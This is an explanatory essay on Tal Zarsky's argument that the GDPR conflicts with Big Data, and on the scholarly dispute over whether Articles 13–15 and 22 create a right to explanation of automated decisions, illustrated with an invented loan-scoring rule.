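# Tal Zarsky on the GDPR's rules for automated decisions and the dispute over a right to explanation

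## The GDPR's rules on automated decisions and Zarsky's place in the dispute

Tal Zarsky is a professor of law at the University of Haifa in Israel who writes about privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic decisions. He wrote his doctorate at Columbia University on data mining, and the University of Haifa's *Tal Zarsky* page lists work on the transparency of automated predictions from well before the EU rewrote its data protection law. His colleagues have since unanimously elected him dean of the faculty, according to the University of Haifa's *New Dean to Our Faculty* (2022).

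Zarsky (2017) argued in *Incompatible* that the EU's new data protection law, including its rules on automated decisions, conflicts with Big Data analysis, which searches very large collections of data for useful patterns. Those rules fill only a few clauses, but scholars disagreed about whether they require a company to explain an algorithm's decision to the person it affects. The heavier that duty is, the more it would change how Big Data analysts work.

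The EU adopted the *General Data Protection Regulation* (European Parliament and Council, 2016), or GDPR, in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. In the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose personal data someone processes, and the controller is the company or public body that decides why and how to process the data. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, pointed out that fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and that the law also applies to companies outside the EU if they process the data of people living in it. Amendments are under negotiation, but the 2016 wording still stands. The member states agreed on their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

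### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Most of the GDPR concerns how controllers collect, store and share data, but Article 22 concerns the decisions they make with it. Its first paragraph gives data subjects a right "not to be subject to" a decision that is based "solely on automated processing, including profiling" and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a "similarly significant" way. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work. The standard example of such a decision is a bank's software rejecting a loan application without any employee looking at it. The word "significant" can be read broadly, and Goodman and Flaxman thought the paragraph might also cover insurance risk assessment, online advertising and recommendation systems.

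The word "solely" is also open to interpretation. If software ranks job applicants and a manager then chooses among them, the software only supports a human decision, and Article 22 does not apply. It is unclear from the article's text whether it applies when the manager approves every ranking without reading it. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, noted that Europe's data protection authorities wrote in draft guidelines in 2017 that a token gesture is not enough and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. On that view, a decision is solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement.

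The second paragraph lists three exceptions. A controller may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. Loans, insurance policies and jobs all begin with a contract, so the first exception could cover many commercial decisions. How many depends on how strictly a court interprets "necessary", since a bank could in principle have its staff assess every application by hand.

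The third paragraph requires safeguards only for decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions. (Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain its own safeguards, so a taxpayer's protection may differ from one country to the next.) The controller must take "suitable measures" to protect the data subject's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. At the least, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, put their own point of view, and contest the decision. The rejected loan applicant can ask for a member of staff, tell that person that her income has gone up since the bank's records were made, and dispute the refusal. The paragraph does not oblige the bank to tell her what the refusal was based on. It is hard to contest a decision well without knowing the reasons for it, and much of the scholarly dispute grew out of that gap.

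The words "at least" make the list a minimum. Even Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, accepted that a future court could add to it, perhaps including an explanation.

The fourth paragraph restricts the exceptions. A controller relying on any of them may not base the decision on special categories of personal data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. This is allowed only if the person has explicitly consented to that use of the data or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and in both cases the controller also needs suitable safeguards. Goodman and Flaxman asked how far the restriction extends, since data outside these categories,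 such as a postcode, can reveal a good deal about ethnicity. If it covers only the listed categories, an algorithm can use postcodes in place of ethnicity, but if it also covers everything that correlates with them, there may be little useful data left.

Article 22 as a whole can be read in two ways, because a right "not to be subject to" a decision may be a ban or a right that each person has to invoke. Under a ban, a controller who automates outside the three exceptions breaks the law even if nobody complains, whereas under the second reading the controller may automate until someone objects. In *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) preferred the second reading but reported that most scholars held the first.

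### What a controller must disclose, and when

Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) use the same wording to set out a separate duty to inform. A controller must tell the data subject that automated decision-making exists, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance of the processing and its "envisaged consequences" for that person. The duty refers to the decisions covered by Article 22(1) and 22(4), and applies "at least in those cases". It does not mention the safeguards in Article 22(3). The GDPR does not define "meaningful" or "logic", although Article 12 requires controllers to communicate in a concise and intelligible form.

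The three provisions differ in timing. Take the loan applicant again:

- When she types her salary and occupation into the bank's form, Article 13 applies, because the bank is collecting data from her directly. It must inform her at that point.
- If the bank also obtains her payment history from a credit agency, Article 14 applies. The bank then has a reasonable period in which to inform her, and a month at most.
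- Article 15 is a right of access, and the bank owes her nothing under it until she asks. She may ask whenever she likes, including after the refusal.

The timing matters because it affects what the bank can tell her. Before there is a decision, the bank can offer only a system-level explanation, a general account of how its scoring works, including which types of data it considers, what the categories are and what the score is for. Once the software has refused her, the bank can also give a decision-level explanation, telling her what score she received, which facts about her went into it and how much weight each carried. Wachter and colleagues drew this distinction (their own term for the system-level kind is "system functionality"). It is the most useful distinction in the debate because people who argued about "the right to explanation" often had different explanations in mind. Articles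 13 and 14 apply when a decision-level explanation is usually still impossible. Article 15 can apply later, but it uses the same words, and one of the scholars' main disagreements was over whether those words require more after a decision than before it.

### Recital 71 and the force of a recital

The GDPR mentions an explanation of individual decisions only in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, where EU legislators set out their reasons before the articles begin. Recital 71 lists safeguards much like those in Article 22(3) and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Article 22 has no equivalent phrase.

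Wachter and colleagues traced the phrase through the drafts. The European Commission's original proposal of 2012 contained no right to an explanation. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed one and put it in the article (then numbered 20), where it would have been binding. The Council, which represents the national governments, suggested in 2014 that the explanation belonged in a recital, and the final text of 2016 put it there. In Parliament's draft, "such assessment" clearly meant an assessment by a human, which the same sentence required. The recital replaces that requirement with "human intervention", so it is no longer clear whether the explanation concerns the machine's decision or the decision of the employee who reviews it.

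Recitals are not legally binding on their own. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". So our loan applicant could not sue the bank for breaching Recital 71, and a regulator could not fine the bank for it.

Recitals still matter when interpreting an act. The same court held in 1997 that the operative part of an act cannot be separated from the reasons given for it, and that anyone interpreting the act must take those reasons into account. So the applicant could argue that an unclear phrase in an article, such as "suitable measures" or "meaningful information", should be read in the light of Recital 71. This argument works only if the article is ambiguous. Wachter and colleagues found no ambiguity in the minimum list of Article 22(3), which they consider complete. Selbst and Powles answered that the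 recital "is not meaningless" and supports the effective use of the rights in Articles 13 to 15 and 22. Both positions are compatible with the Court's case law. They differ over how clear the articles are, which case law on recitals in general cannot settle.

### What the GDPR inherited from 1995

Much of this text was already two decades old. Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), usually called the Data Protection Directive, had required member states to grant people a right against solely automated decisions that evaluated traits such as their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. Thouvenin and colleagues trace the provision to France, which insisted on it and already had a comparable rule in its own law. Article 12(a) of the Directive added a right of access that included "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing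 of data", at least for automated decisions of this kind. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 15 did not mention an explanation.

The changes of 2016 did not all point in one direction:

| | 1995 Directive | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Each member state passed its own law to carry it out | Applies directly in every member state |
| Exceptions | Contract at the data subject's request; authorising law | Contract, whoever requested it; authorising law; explicit consent |
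| Safeguards named in the article | Putting one's point of view | Human intervention, putting one's point of view, contesting the decision |
| Special categories of data | No separate limit for automated decisions | Limit in Article 22(4) |
| Information about the logic | On request | Unprompted under Articles 13 and 14, on request under Article 15 |
| Maximum fine | Left to national law | 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue |

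The GDPR gave data subjects stronger means of challenging automated decisions, and they no longer had to ask to learn that a controller made such decisions. It also added an exception for consent and loosened the one for contracts, so controllers may make some automated decisions that the Directive did not permit.

The meaning of "the logic involved" was still unsettled when the GDPR replaced the Directive. Wachter and colleagues found that courts had hardly tested the provision in more than twenty years. They also cited a 2010 report on the member states' laws, which suggested that each country had been left to define the scope of the right and called for the requirements to be clarified. The GDPR repeated the phrase with the word "meaningful" in front of it and attached far larger fines, but lawyers had little guidance beyond the text, its drafting history and a limited record of national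 practice.

### The order of the texts

Zarsky had a part in the dispute before he published on it. Wachter and colleagues thanked him, together with the Norwegian-based scholar Lee Bygrave, for "pioneering and groundbreaking work that inspired this paper" and for reviewing it in depth. His own article, however, took up a different question. The other three papers are mainly about what the GDPR requires of controllers who automate decisions; Zarsky was mainly concerned with whether requirements of this kind make sense for Big Data at all. The four texts appeared within about a year and a half:

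- **June 2016.** Goodman and Flaxman, both at Oxford, circulated a short paper for a machine learning workshop, in which they wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation. *AI Magazine* published it in 2017.
- **First half of 2017.** Wachter and colleagues replied in the second issue of that year's *International Data Privacy Law* that the GDPR contains no right to a decision-level explanation, only a limited "right to be informed" about the system.
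- **August 2017.** Zarsky dated his article 8 August and posted it online on 22 August. It appeared in the *Seton Hall Law Review*, an American journal.
- **Late 2017.** Selbst and Powles, working in New York, answered both Oxford papers in the fourth issue of *International Data Privacy Law*. They located a right to explanation in Articles 13 to 15, and cited Zarsky on how little guidance existed for applying the rules.

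## Three readings of the same provisions: Goodman and Flaxman, Wachter and co-authors, Selbst and Powles

The three papers give different answers to a practical question: what does a bank have to tell an applicant after its software has refused her? Take an invented bank that lends to anyone who scores at least 500 under this rule:

score = 400 + 50 × years in job − 40 × missed payments

An applicant with three years in her job and two missed payments scores 400 + 150 − 80 = 470, so the software refuses her. The bank could show her the whole rule or tell her only that it considers job tenure and missed payments. Real scoring systems use far more data, but the main disagreement arises even with these two facts.

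### A claim for computer scientists

Goodman and Flaxman spent little of their paper on legal argument. Their abstract describes a user who asks about a decision "made about them", so they seem to have meant an explanation of the individual decision.

Goodman and Flaxman changed their legal basis between versions of their paper. In the first, as Selbst and Powles report, they relied on Recital 71, which they quoted as promising an explanation of the decision reached after "[algorithmic] assessment". By adding that word, they assumed that the recital refers to the machine's decision and not a human reviewer's. In later versions they left the recital out of this argument and relied on Articles 13 and 14, presumably because recitals are not binding. Those articles are binding, but they do not mention a decision that the controller has already made. Goodman and Flaxman did not explain how a duty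 to describe a system's logic becomes a duty to give reasons for one refusal. They also did not discuss the identical wording of Article 15.

They were more specific about what an explanation should contain. They wrote that it should, at a minimum, give "an account of how input features relate to predictions", where input features are the facts that go into the model. A reader should be able to tell which features matter most, and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for someone from a minority. Despite the abstract, these questions are about the system as a whole, but they are still demanding. To explain how job tenure and missed payments relate to the score, the invented bank would have to do more than list the two factors. It would have to reveal at least roughly how much each one counts.

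Goodman and Flaxman borrowed from the sociologist Jenna Burrell a list of three obstacles to transparency: companies hide their methods, most people cannot read code, and some models are too complex for human reasoning. They thought that Article 13 partly removed the first obstacle and that Article 12, which requires intelligible communication, addressed the second. Neither article removes the third. A linear model like the invented bank's is easy to interpret, but a neural network combines its inputs through many layers of learned weights, and Goodman and Flaxman asked what hope there was of explaining those weights. They saw promise in methods that measure how strongly each input influences the output without examining the model's internal workings. They left open whether companies would have to disclose their algorithms or training data.

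### The search for a binding provision

Wachter and colleagues asked which provision could support a right to a decision-level explanation. They first classed criteria, decision trees and classification structures as part of a system-level explanation, and the weighting of features and information about comparison groups as part of a decision-level one. On this scheme, the invented bank gives a system-level explanation when it names its two factors, but the numbers 50 and 40 belong to a decision-level explanation, even though they are the same for every applicant. Much of the later argument depends on this classification.

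Wachter and colleagues examined three possible bases for a right to explanation. One was Article 22(3), whose safeguards do not include an explanation. They also argued that recitals are a weak basis, and that because a regulator can fine a controller for neglecting a duty, the law must first state the duty explicitly and beyond doubt.

Wachter and co-authors also argued from the drafting history. In its report of 21 November 2013, for which Jan Philipp Albrecht was rapporteur, the European Parliament (2013) proposed a binding right to an explanation and a bar on significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The Council's 2014 draft moved the explanation to a recital and listed the other safeguards only as examples, after the words "such as". The final text made those safeguards mandatory, but not the explanation. Wachter and co-authors concluded that the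 legislators had considered a binding right to an explanation of individual decisions and chosen not to adopt it.

Wachter and co-authors argued that the notification duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not create a right to explanation because they apply before there is a decision to explain, though they admitted that the longer deadline in Article 14 makes this less clear. They also objected to combining these duties with the safeguards in Article 22(3), which Articles 13 and 14 do not mention.

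The right of access in Article 15 was harder for Wachter and colleagues to deal with, because the applicant can use it after the refusal. They argued from the wording that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future and makes little sense once the decision has been made. The German version refers to the consequences the controller intends, which suggests a statement of purpose rather than of reasons. And if the legislators had meant Article 15 to cover an explanation of the decision reached, they could have said so, as they did in Recital 71. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that semantics alone cannot provide certainty, and for further support they looked at how national authorities had treated the similar right of access in the 1995 Directive.

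### German practice and the SCHUFA ruling

National practice mostly favoured limited disclosure. Wachter and colleagues reported that controllers in France and the United Kingdom had to name the factors they considered but not the exact weights. Austrian practice was less consistent. Austria's data protection commission once indicated that the right to know the logic could cover the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets, but this was hypothetical because the complainant had not invoked that right.

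Section 6a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act let someone who received an unfavourable automated decision ask for the main reasons. It also contained a right to learn the "logical structure" of the processing. Wachter and colleagues reasoned that if a right to learn the logic already covered the reasons for a decision, German lawmakers would not have needed a separate right to reasons. This is a fair inference from the statute, but they weakened it in their footnotes, where they noted that the provision on logical structure could also cover explanations after a decision, and that German commentators treated the two rights alike when discussing trade secrets.

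The best-known German case concerned SCHUFA, a credit agency whose scores help businesses judge whether a customer will pay. *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014), a press release from Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner, describes the facts. A woman's car financing at first fell through because SCHUFA supplied incorrect information about her. SCHUFA sent her a credit report and an overview of the data used to calculate her score, and she sued for more. On 28 January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected her claim. It held that a credit agency must disclose which personal data it stores and uses in the score, but not the comparison groups or the weight of each factor. The court found that the legislature had wanted to protect the agencies' trade secrets, above all the scoring formula.

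If the invented bank followed this ruling, it would tell the applicant that it had used her three years and her two missed payments, but would not disclose the 50 and the 40. She could then correct a wrong entry, which is valuable, since the SCHUFA dispute began with one. The commissioner, Jörg Klingbeil, thought this was not enough. He said people can exercise their data protection rights only if they know what data others collect about them and how that data is evaluated. He and two consumer representatives asked the federal parliament to change the law.

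The ruling is weaker evidence about automated decisions than it first appears. As Wachter and colleagues pointed out, the court found that no automated decision had been made, because the software had only prepared the evidence for a human's decision. It therefore declined to rule on how much of the "logic involved" a person may learn. The case does show how readily a German court would protect a scoring formula, and how a controller might escape the rules by having an employee take the last step. The Parliament's word "predominantly" would have narrowed that gap.

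Wachter and colleagues accepted a "right to be informed", but it covers only a system-level explanation, and trade secrets may limit it further. They recommended adding a right to explanation to Article 22(3) if legislators intended one, because the right to contest a decision may be meaningless to a person who cannot understand the decision. They also warned that requiring every model to be interpretable could put innovation at risk. Their title describes the law as they read it in 2017, and people who cite it as an argument against explanations in general misread them.

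### Information that a person can use

Selbst and Powles thought both Oxford papers had paid too little attention to the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". They read Articles 13 to 15 as the source of a right to explanation and Article 22 only as support for it. They take "meaningful" to mean meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training. The information must also, at a minimum, let her exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law, so she needs to understand a refusal well enough to contest it or to judge whether she has a discrimination claim.

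Selbst and Powles preferred this test to one based on autonomy. People may value an explanation for its own sake, but they differ so much in what satisfies them that a court would struggle to say how much is enough, and a company could meet the vaguer standard with what Selbst and Powles called an "autonomy placebo". Their test also allows different methods of explanation. A rule that always required the principal factors might exclude a neural network that its developers could explain usefully in some other way. They found some support for this flexibility in the French and Dutch translations, which refer to "useful" information. They did not say how far the right extends, or whether the words about consequences require an account tailored to each person.

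Selbst and Powles disagreed with Wachter and colleagues partly over terminology. A system-level explanation is still an explanation, so anyone who accepts a right to one accepts some right to explanation. Selbst and Powles worried that the first company to be sued would cite the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper and ignore its contents. They read one of its sentences less carefully. They took it to mean that the GDPR offers less protection than the Directive, and called it "unfathomable". In the preprint, that sentence compared the GDPR with "some current data protection laws" that countries had made under the Directive, and Germany's law did contain an express right to reasons. But Wachter and colleagues also considered the GDPR's right of access narrower in its wording than the Directive's.

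Selbst and Powles's more important objection was technical. They argued that Wachter and colleagues relied too heavily on the distinction between system and decision, because most trained models are deterministic. The same data always produce the same result, and the same rules and weights apply to every case. Anyone who has a complete explanation of the system and the applicant's data can therefore work out why it refused her.

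### What the weights add

With the invented bank's full rule, the applicant can do this on paper. She sees that her tenure earned 150 points, that her missed payments took away 80, and that she fell 30 points short. She can do the same sum before she applies, since she knows her own data, so the timing objection also fails here. The bank could give her the reasons for a refusal in advance by printing its rule on the application form. Selbst and Powles added that Articles 13 to 15 do not mention the timing of the decision. They also thought it circular to limit Articles 13 and 14 because they apply before a decision, and then to limit Article 15, which can apply after one, because it uses the same words.

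Now suppose that the bank names its two factors and gives her the score of 470, but withholds the weights. Many different rules fit that information, and they have different consequences for her:

| | The bank's rule | Another rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 400 + 50 × years − 40 × missed payments | 400 + 30 × years − 10 × missed payments |
| Her score | 470, refused | 470, refused |
| With one missed payment fewer | 510, approved | 480, refused |
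| With no missed payments | 550, approved | 490, refused |
| With one more year in her job | 520, approved | 500, approved |

She may believe that the bank recorded one missed payment by mistake. Correcting it would get her the loan under the first formula but not under the second. With only the list of factors, she can check the entry but cannot know whether it is worth disputing. Selbst and Powles similarly argued that a list of features without weights would permit some error checking but "is not much of an explanation".

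The example favours them because the rule is so short. A neural network can be just as deterministic, but an applicant who ran her data through a copy of it would get the same refusal each time without learning the reasons. Selbst and Powles acknowledged that many systems were not explainable at either level, and that a controller might then have to change the system or stop using it. They claimed only that where a meaningful system-level explanation exists, a decision-level one does too. The hardest case for that claim is an explanation based on averages. If a bank tests its model and reports which facts usually matter most, a typical applicant learns a good deal, but an unusual one may learn nothing. Selbst and Powles replied that the right belongs to each person, so the unusual applicant has not received meaningful information.

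For a simple model, the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Wachter and colleagues conceded that full disclosure of a linear model, such as the invented bank's, could show in advance how it would produce decisions. Selbst and Powles did not claim that the GDPR always requires a complete explanation of the system. The remaining dispute is over how much the bank may withhold, especially whether it may withhold the weights.

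A compromise is hard to find. If the bank tells the applicant that her tenure earned her 150 points and her missed payments lost her 80, she can divide by three and by two and recover the whole formula. The bank could instead tell her that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. From this counterfactual explanation, she could learn only that each missed payment takes off at least 30 points. That would be enough for her to dispute a wrong entry, but it would not tell her how heavily her short tenure counted, which she might need to know if she had changed jobs after maternity leave and suspected discrimination. Under Selbst and Powles's proposed test, the bank's answer would have to depend on which right she was trying to use.

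### Drafting history and trade secrets

Selbst and Powles considered the drafting history inconclusive. They argued that negotiators made and rejected many proposals, and that failing to agree on an addition to the old Directive's text does not show that they opposed the addition's purpose. The negotiators may also have left an explanation out of Article 22 because they thought Articles 12 to 15 already provided for one. This suggestion is speculative, but the history proves less than Wachter and colleagues inferred from it. It is good evidence that the legislators did not want an explanation among the mandatory safeguards of Article 22(3), but poor evidence about Articles 13 to 15, where the disputed phrase has a separate origin in the Directive's right of access. And since the Parliament had asked for an explanation of a decision reached after human assessment, the rejection of its proposal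 is weak evidence about whether legislators opposed a right to the software's own reasons.

On trade secrets, Selbst and Powles replied that the German and other national precedents interpreted a law that the GDPR had repealed, and that the new text gave more weight to explanation. They also criticised Wachter and colleagues for dismissing Recital 71 because recitals are not binding, while relying on Recitals 47 and 63 to protect the controller's secrets. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Selbst and Powles, who used Recital 71 to support their own reading. They also went too far in writing that no article supported the controller's side. Article 15(4) provides that the right to a copy of one's data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Its wording limits only the right to a copy, so it is arguable whether it protects a scoring formula.

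Recital 63 explicitly mentions trade secrets but adds that they should not lead a controller to refuse the data subject all information. A bank that discloses its two factors but not their weights has not refused all information, so the recital leaves unclear whether the applicant is entitled to the weights.

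## Zarsky's argument that the rules do not fit Big Data

Zarsky argued in *Incompatible* that the GDPR is incompatible with the data environment that Big Data creates. He took the title from Article 5 of the GDPR, which forbids controllers to reuse personal data in a way that is "incompatible" with the purposes for which they collected it.

Zarsky thought the GDPR handles four concepts badly: purpose specification (a controller must say in advance what it wants the data for), data minimisation (it may process no more data than that purpose requires), special categories, and automated decisions. Meyer (2018), in *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem and Europe's New Data Protection Law*, quoted a leading internet law academic who also saw a conflict and called Big Data "completely opposed to the basis of data protection".

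Zarsky feared, among other outcomes, that companies would comply with the GDPR and do worse analysis as a result, so he cannot have meant that they are unable to comply. Some readers have taken his title too literally. Kesa and Kerikmäe (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the GDPR*, cite him for the opinion that artificial intelligence and the GDPR are not compatible at all.

### What the rules could cost

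Purpose specification clearly creates difficulties for an analyst who is looking for patterns that nobody expected. The problem with Article 22, the rule on automated decisions, is less obvious, since it limits what a bank may do with its software's output but not how much data the bank collects or how it trains the software.

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and its software decides each of them in under a second. If the lender's staff had to spend fifteen minutes on every application, they would need 25,000 hours, or about fifteen full-time employees. The decisions may also become less accurate. Software may find a pattern among hundreds of variables that no employee can follow, so an employee who has to form her own judgement will either ignore the pattern or approve whatever the software recommends.

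The duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" could reduce accuracy in another way. If a lender can meet it only with an interpretable model, meaning one whose reasoning a person can follow from inputs to output, the lender gives up any extra accuracy a more complex model would bring. An article in Tech Policy Press acknowledges that this trade-off exists. If a complex model turned away 400 of every 10,000 people who would have repaid their loans, and an interpretable one turned away 500, switching to the interpretable model would deny loans to 100 more of them, although each would be better able to find out why.

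Zarsky predicts in his abstract that analysis under the GDPR could become "suboptimal and inefficient", but he does not quantify the loss there. The size of the loss depends on how much Big Data is worth, which was also disputed. Europe's data protection authorities, quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had written that the real value of Big Data "still remains to be proven".

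The abstract criticises the GDPR's treatment of automated decisions as a whole and does not mention explanations. People arguing about the right to explanation still read Zarsky's work, and Wachter (2019) later listed *Incompatible* among her references in *Data protection in the age of big data*.

### What Article 22 is for

A rule can be burdensome and still be worth having, so Article 22's burdens have to be weighed against its purpose. Legal scholars have found that purpose hard to identify. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, complained that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considered aims ranging from making decisions accurate to protecting people's dignity, and concluded that the right had achieved none of them.

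Zarsky's complaint about inefficiency is a stronger objection to some of these motives than to others. If Article 22 exists to prevent wrong decisions, it defeats its purpose whenever it pushes lenders towards methods that make more of them. But legislators may choose to accept less accurate decisions if their aim is to protect dignity. Court hearings are also slow and expensive, and few people think that is reason enough to deny a defendant one.

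Zarsky also objected that the GDPR in general would not necessarily give Europeans more privacy in return. Whether a rule increases privacy is a reasonable test for data minimisation but a poor one for Article 22. When a bank employee reviews a refusal, the applicant gains a chance to change the result, but if anything she has less privacy, because one more person reads her file.

### Irrelevance or inefficiency

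According to the abstract, many of the GDPR's provisions could quickly become irrelevant. Alternatively, they could change how analysts work for the worse, which would stall innovation in Europe and leave Europeans with fewer of the benefits of Big Data.

Whether the GDPR's rules for automated decisions are more likely to be irrelevant or inefficient depends partly on who is right about the law. If a bank owes its applicants only a general description of its system, as Wachter and colleagues argued, it can publish a few paragraphs on its website without changing its software, and the rules risk being irrelevant. If it owes them information they can use, as Selbst and Powles argued, it may have to replace a model that it cannot explain, which risks inefficiency. Zarsky's argument therefore applies under either reading, but for different reasons.

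In 2017 there was good evidence for Zarsky's view that Article 22 would be irrelevant. The earlier rule on automated decisions had existed for two decades, and *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) observes that this 1995 rule was hardly ever applied in practice. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, gives reasons to expect the same of Article 22. Very few systems decide without any human involvement, even if the human's part is often nominal, and fewer still make significant decisions that way. Some commercial decisions look trivial one at a time but are significant together, and a rule about single decisions can easily miss them. Later court rulings have made Article 22 harder to avoid than this suggests.

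*Enslaving the Algorithm* raises the further problem that the GDPR covers only personal data, while an algorithm can affect people without using any. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (2020) illustrates this with loans. A lender trains a model on the records of past borrowers, including their jobs, their education and whether they defaulted. Those records are personal data. The trained model is not, because it only links combinations of characteristics to a likelihood of default and applies to anyone who has them. When the lender runs a new applicant's details through the model, her details and the resulting risk score are personal data. She has rights over both, but the correlations used to produce the score came from other people's loans and are not about any particular person. Zarsky makes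 a similar point in his abstract, where he says that Big Data can harm individuals who are only indirectly affected by the analysis.

### Outcomes between the two

The abstract names two possibilities, irrelevance and inefficiency, but there are others, and Zarsky may have thought so too. *Situating Data Science in the Wake of the GDPR* (Greene, 2019) has a section on "Zarsky's Three Prognoses", so the abstract probably simplifies his view.

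The structure of Article 22 allows an intermediate outcome. A lender that can rely on the contract or consent exception may let its software decide every application, and needs a human only when somebody asks for one. If the lender with 100,000 applications refuses 30,000 of them, and 2% of the people refused ask for a review, it must carry out 600 reviews. At fifteen minutes each, these would take 150 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for reviewing every application. Even if a tenth of those refused asked, the reviews would take only 750 hours. The rule would then have some effect without requiring much staff time. But the reviews take little time because so few people ask for them, and someone who does not know that she can ask gets no benefit from the rule.

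Courts and regulators could also interpret the GDPR in a way that leaves enough room for Big Data. The IAPP described Article 22 as a compromise, one of the last points the negotiators settled, and listed it among several "opaque provisions" whose effect on Big Data was still uncertain. Vague rules are harder to comply with but easier to adapt. The European Parliament's researchers identified the same four areas of tension as Zarsky but drew a milder conclusion, pointing to ways of interpreting the rules. They also found that the GDPR's text contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "big data", which they attributed to its drafters' focus on the internet. The missing terms support Zarsky's argument less than they might seem to, because the definition of profiling covers much of what Big Data analysts do without naming their methods.

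Mayer-Schönberger and Padova made a more optimistic case in *Regime Change?* (2016), more than a year before Zarsky published. They found that the GDPR tightened the rules on collecting data, but they had a mixed view of its limits on reusing and keeping data, which they thought left some room for Big Data.

Article 5 partly supports Mayer-Schönberger and Padova. Under the sentence from which Zarsky took his title, further processing for statistical purposes, with suitable safeguards, does not count as incompatible with the original purpose. An analyst could therefore search a bank's old payment records for patterns that nobody had in mind when the bank collected them. However, under Recital 162, statistical processing implies that nobody uses the results to support decisions about a particular person, so the bank could hardly rely on this provision when it refuses an applicant. Their answer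 to Zarsky is better on purpose specification than on automated decisions.

Legislators could also change the law. Paal, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law And Vice Versa*, agrees with Zarsky that the GDPR's main principles conflict with how AI works, and suggests a separate legal basis for processing data with AI. Kesa and Kerikmäe propose clearer definitions and some redrafting.

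### Explaining a model without simplifying it

The prediction of inefficiency assumes that explaining a decision requires a simple model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell tried to avoid this requirement in *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box* (2018). A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what change in her data would have reversed the decision. It doesn't describe how the model works, so the bank can produce one for a neural network as well as for a short scoring formula.

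The method is a search. A program starts with the applicant's record, alters it, runs the altered version through the model, and looks for the smallest alteration that turns a refusal into an approval. It needs a way to compare alterations of different kinds, such as a higher income and a cleaner payment record. One solution is to divide each change by the typical spread of that fact among applicants, and add up the results:

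distance = sum of (size of each change ÷ typical spread of that fact)

Suppose the model would approve the applicant if she earned €4,000 more or had one fewer missed payment. If the typical spread is €10,000 for income and one for missed payments, the change in income has a distance of 0.4 and the change in payments a distance of 1, so the program would report the change in income. That may be the less useful answer, because she cannot easily earn €4,000 more but might be able to show that the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake. A bank that wanted to help her would report both changes.

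Tech Policy Press objects to after-the-fact explanations in general because many of them approximate a complex model with a simpler one, and the approximation becomes less reliable as the model becomes more complex. This objection mostly does not apply to a counterfactual explanation, because the bank can check it by running the altered record through the real model. The explanation still leaves out the weights, and it holds only while the model and the rest of the applicant's record stay the same. But if a counterfactual explanation is enough to meet the legal duty, a lender can comply without losing any accuracy, and Zarsky's prediction of inefficiency is much weaker, at least for explanations.

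### Gaming

A precise explanation creates a different problem, because an applicant who knows exactly what to change may change it only for show. Zarsky had worried about this for years. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, quote his example of American tax audits, which draws on Bernard Harcourt's work. If the tax authority audits people who meet certain criteria and the criteria become public, everyone else learns that they can cheat without much risk. Publishing the model would then increase tax evasion.

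Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) developed this worry into a general account in *The Algorithm Game*. They define gaming as changing one's behaviour to affect an algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic it is meant to measure. A loan applicant is gaming if she borrows money from her brother for a week to inflate her bank balance, but not if she pays off a debt, because that makes her more likely to repay the loan. Companies respond to gaming by adjusting their algorithms, people respond to the adjustments, and the law can encourage or discourage moves on either side.

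Bambauer and Zarsky found that the law's effects on gaming were mixed, and they judged those effects by fairness and autonomy as well as accuracy and efficiency. Their abstract does not treat secrecy as the obvious remedy. Its main examples are credit scoring, employment, criminal investigation and corporate reputation, and it does not mention the GDPR.

Cofone and Strandburg, whom Bambauer and Zarsky had thanked for their help, replied to the broader claim that disclosure leads to gaming. They argued that people can game algorithms in far fewer situations than companies and governments suggest. Gaming is possible only because decision-makers rely on proxies, which are observable facts used in place of the quality they care about. Applicants can rarely break into a database and falsify those facts, so they have to change the behaviour behind them. Cofone and Strandburg therefore ask how closely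 the proxy follows the real quality, how easily a person can alter the proxy, and whether doing so leads to a mistaken decision.

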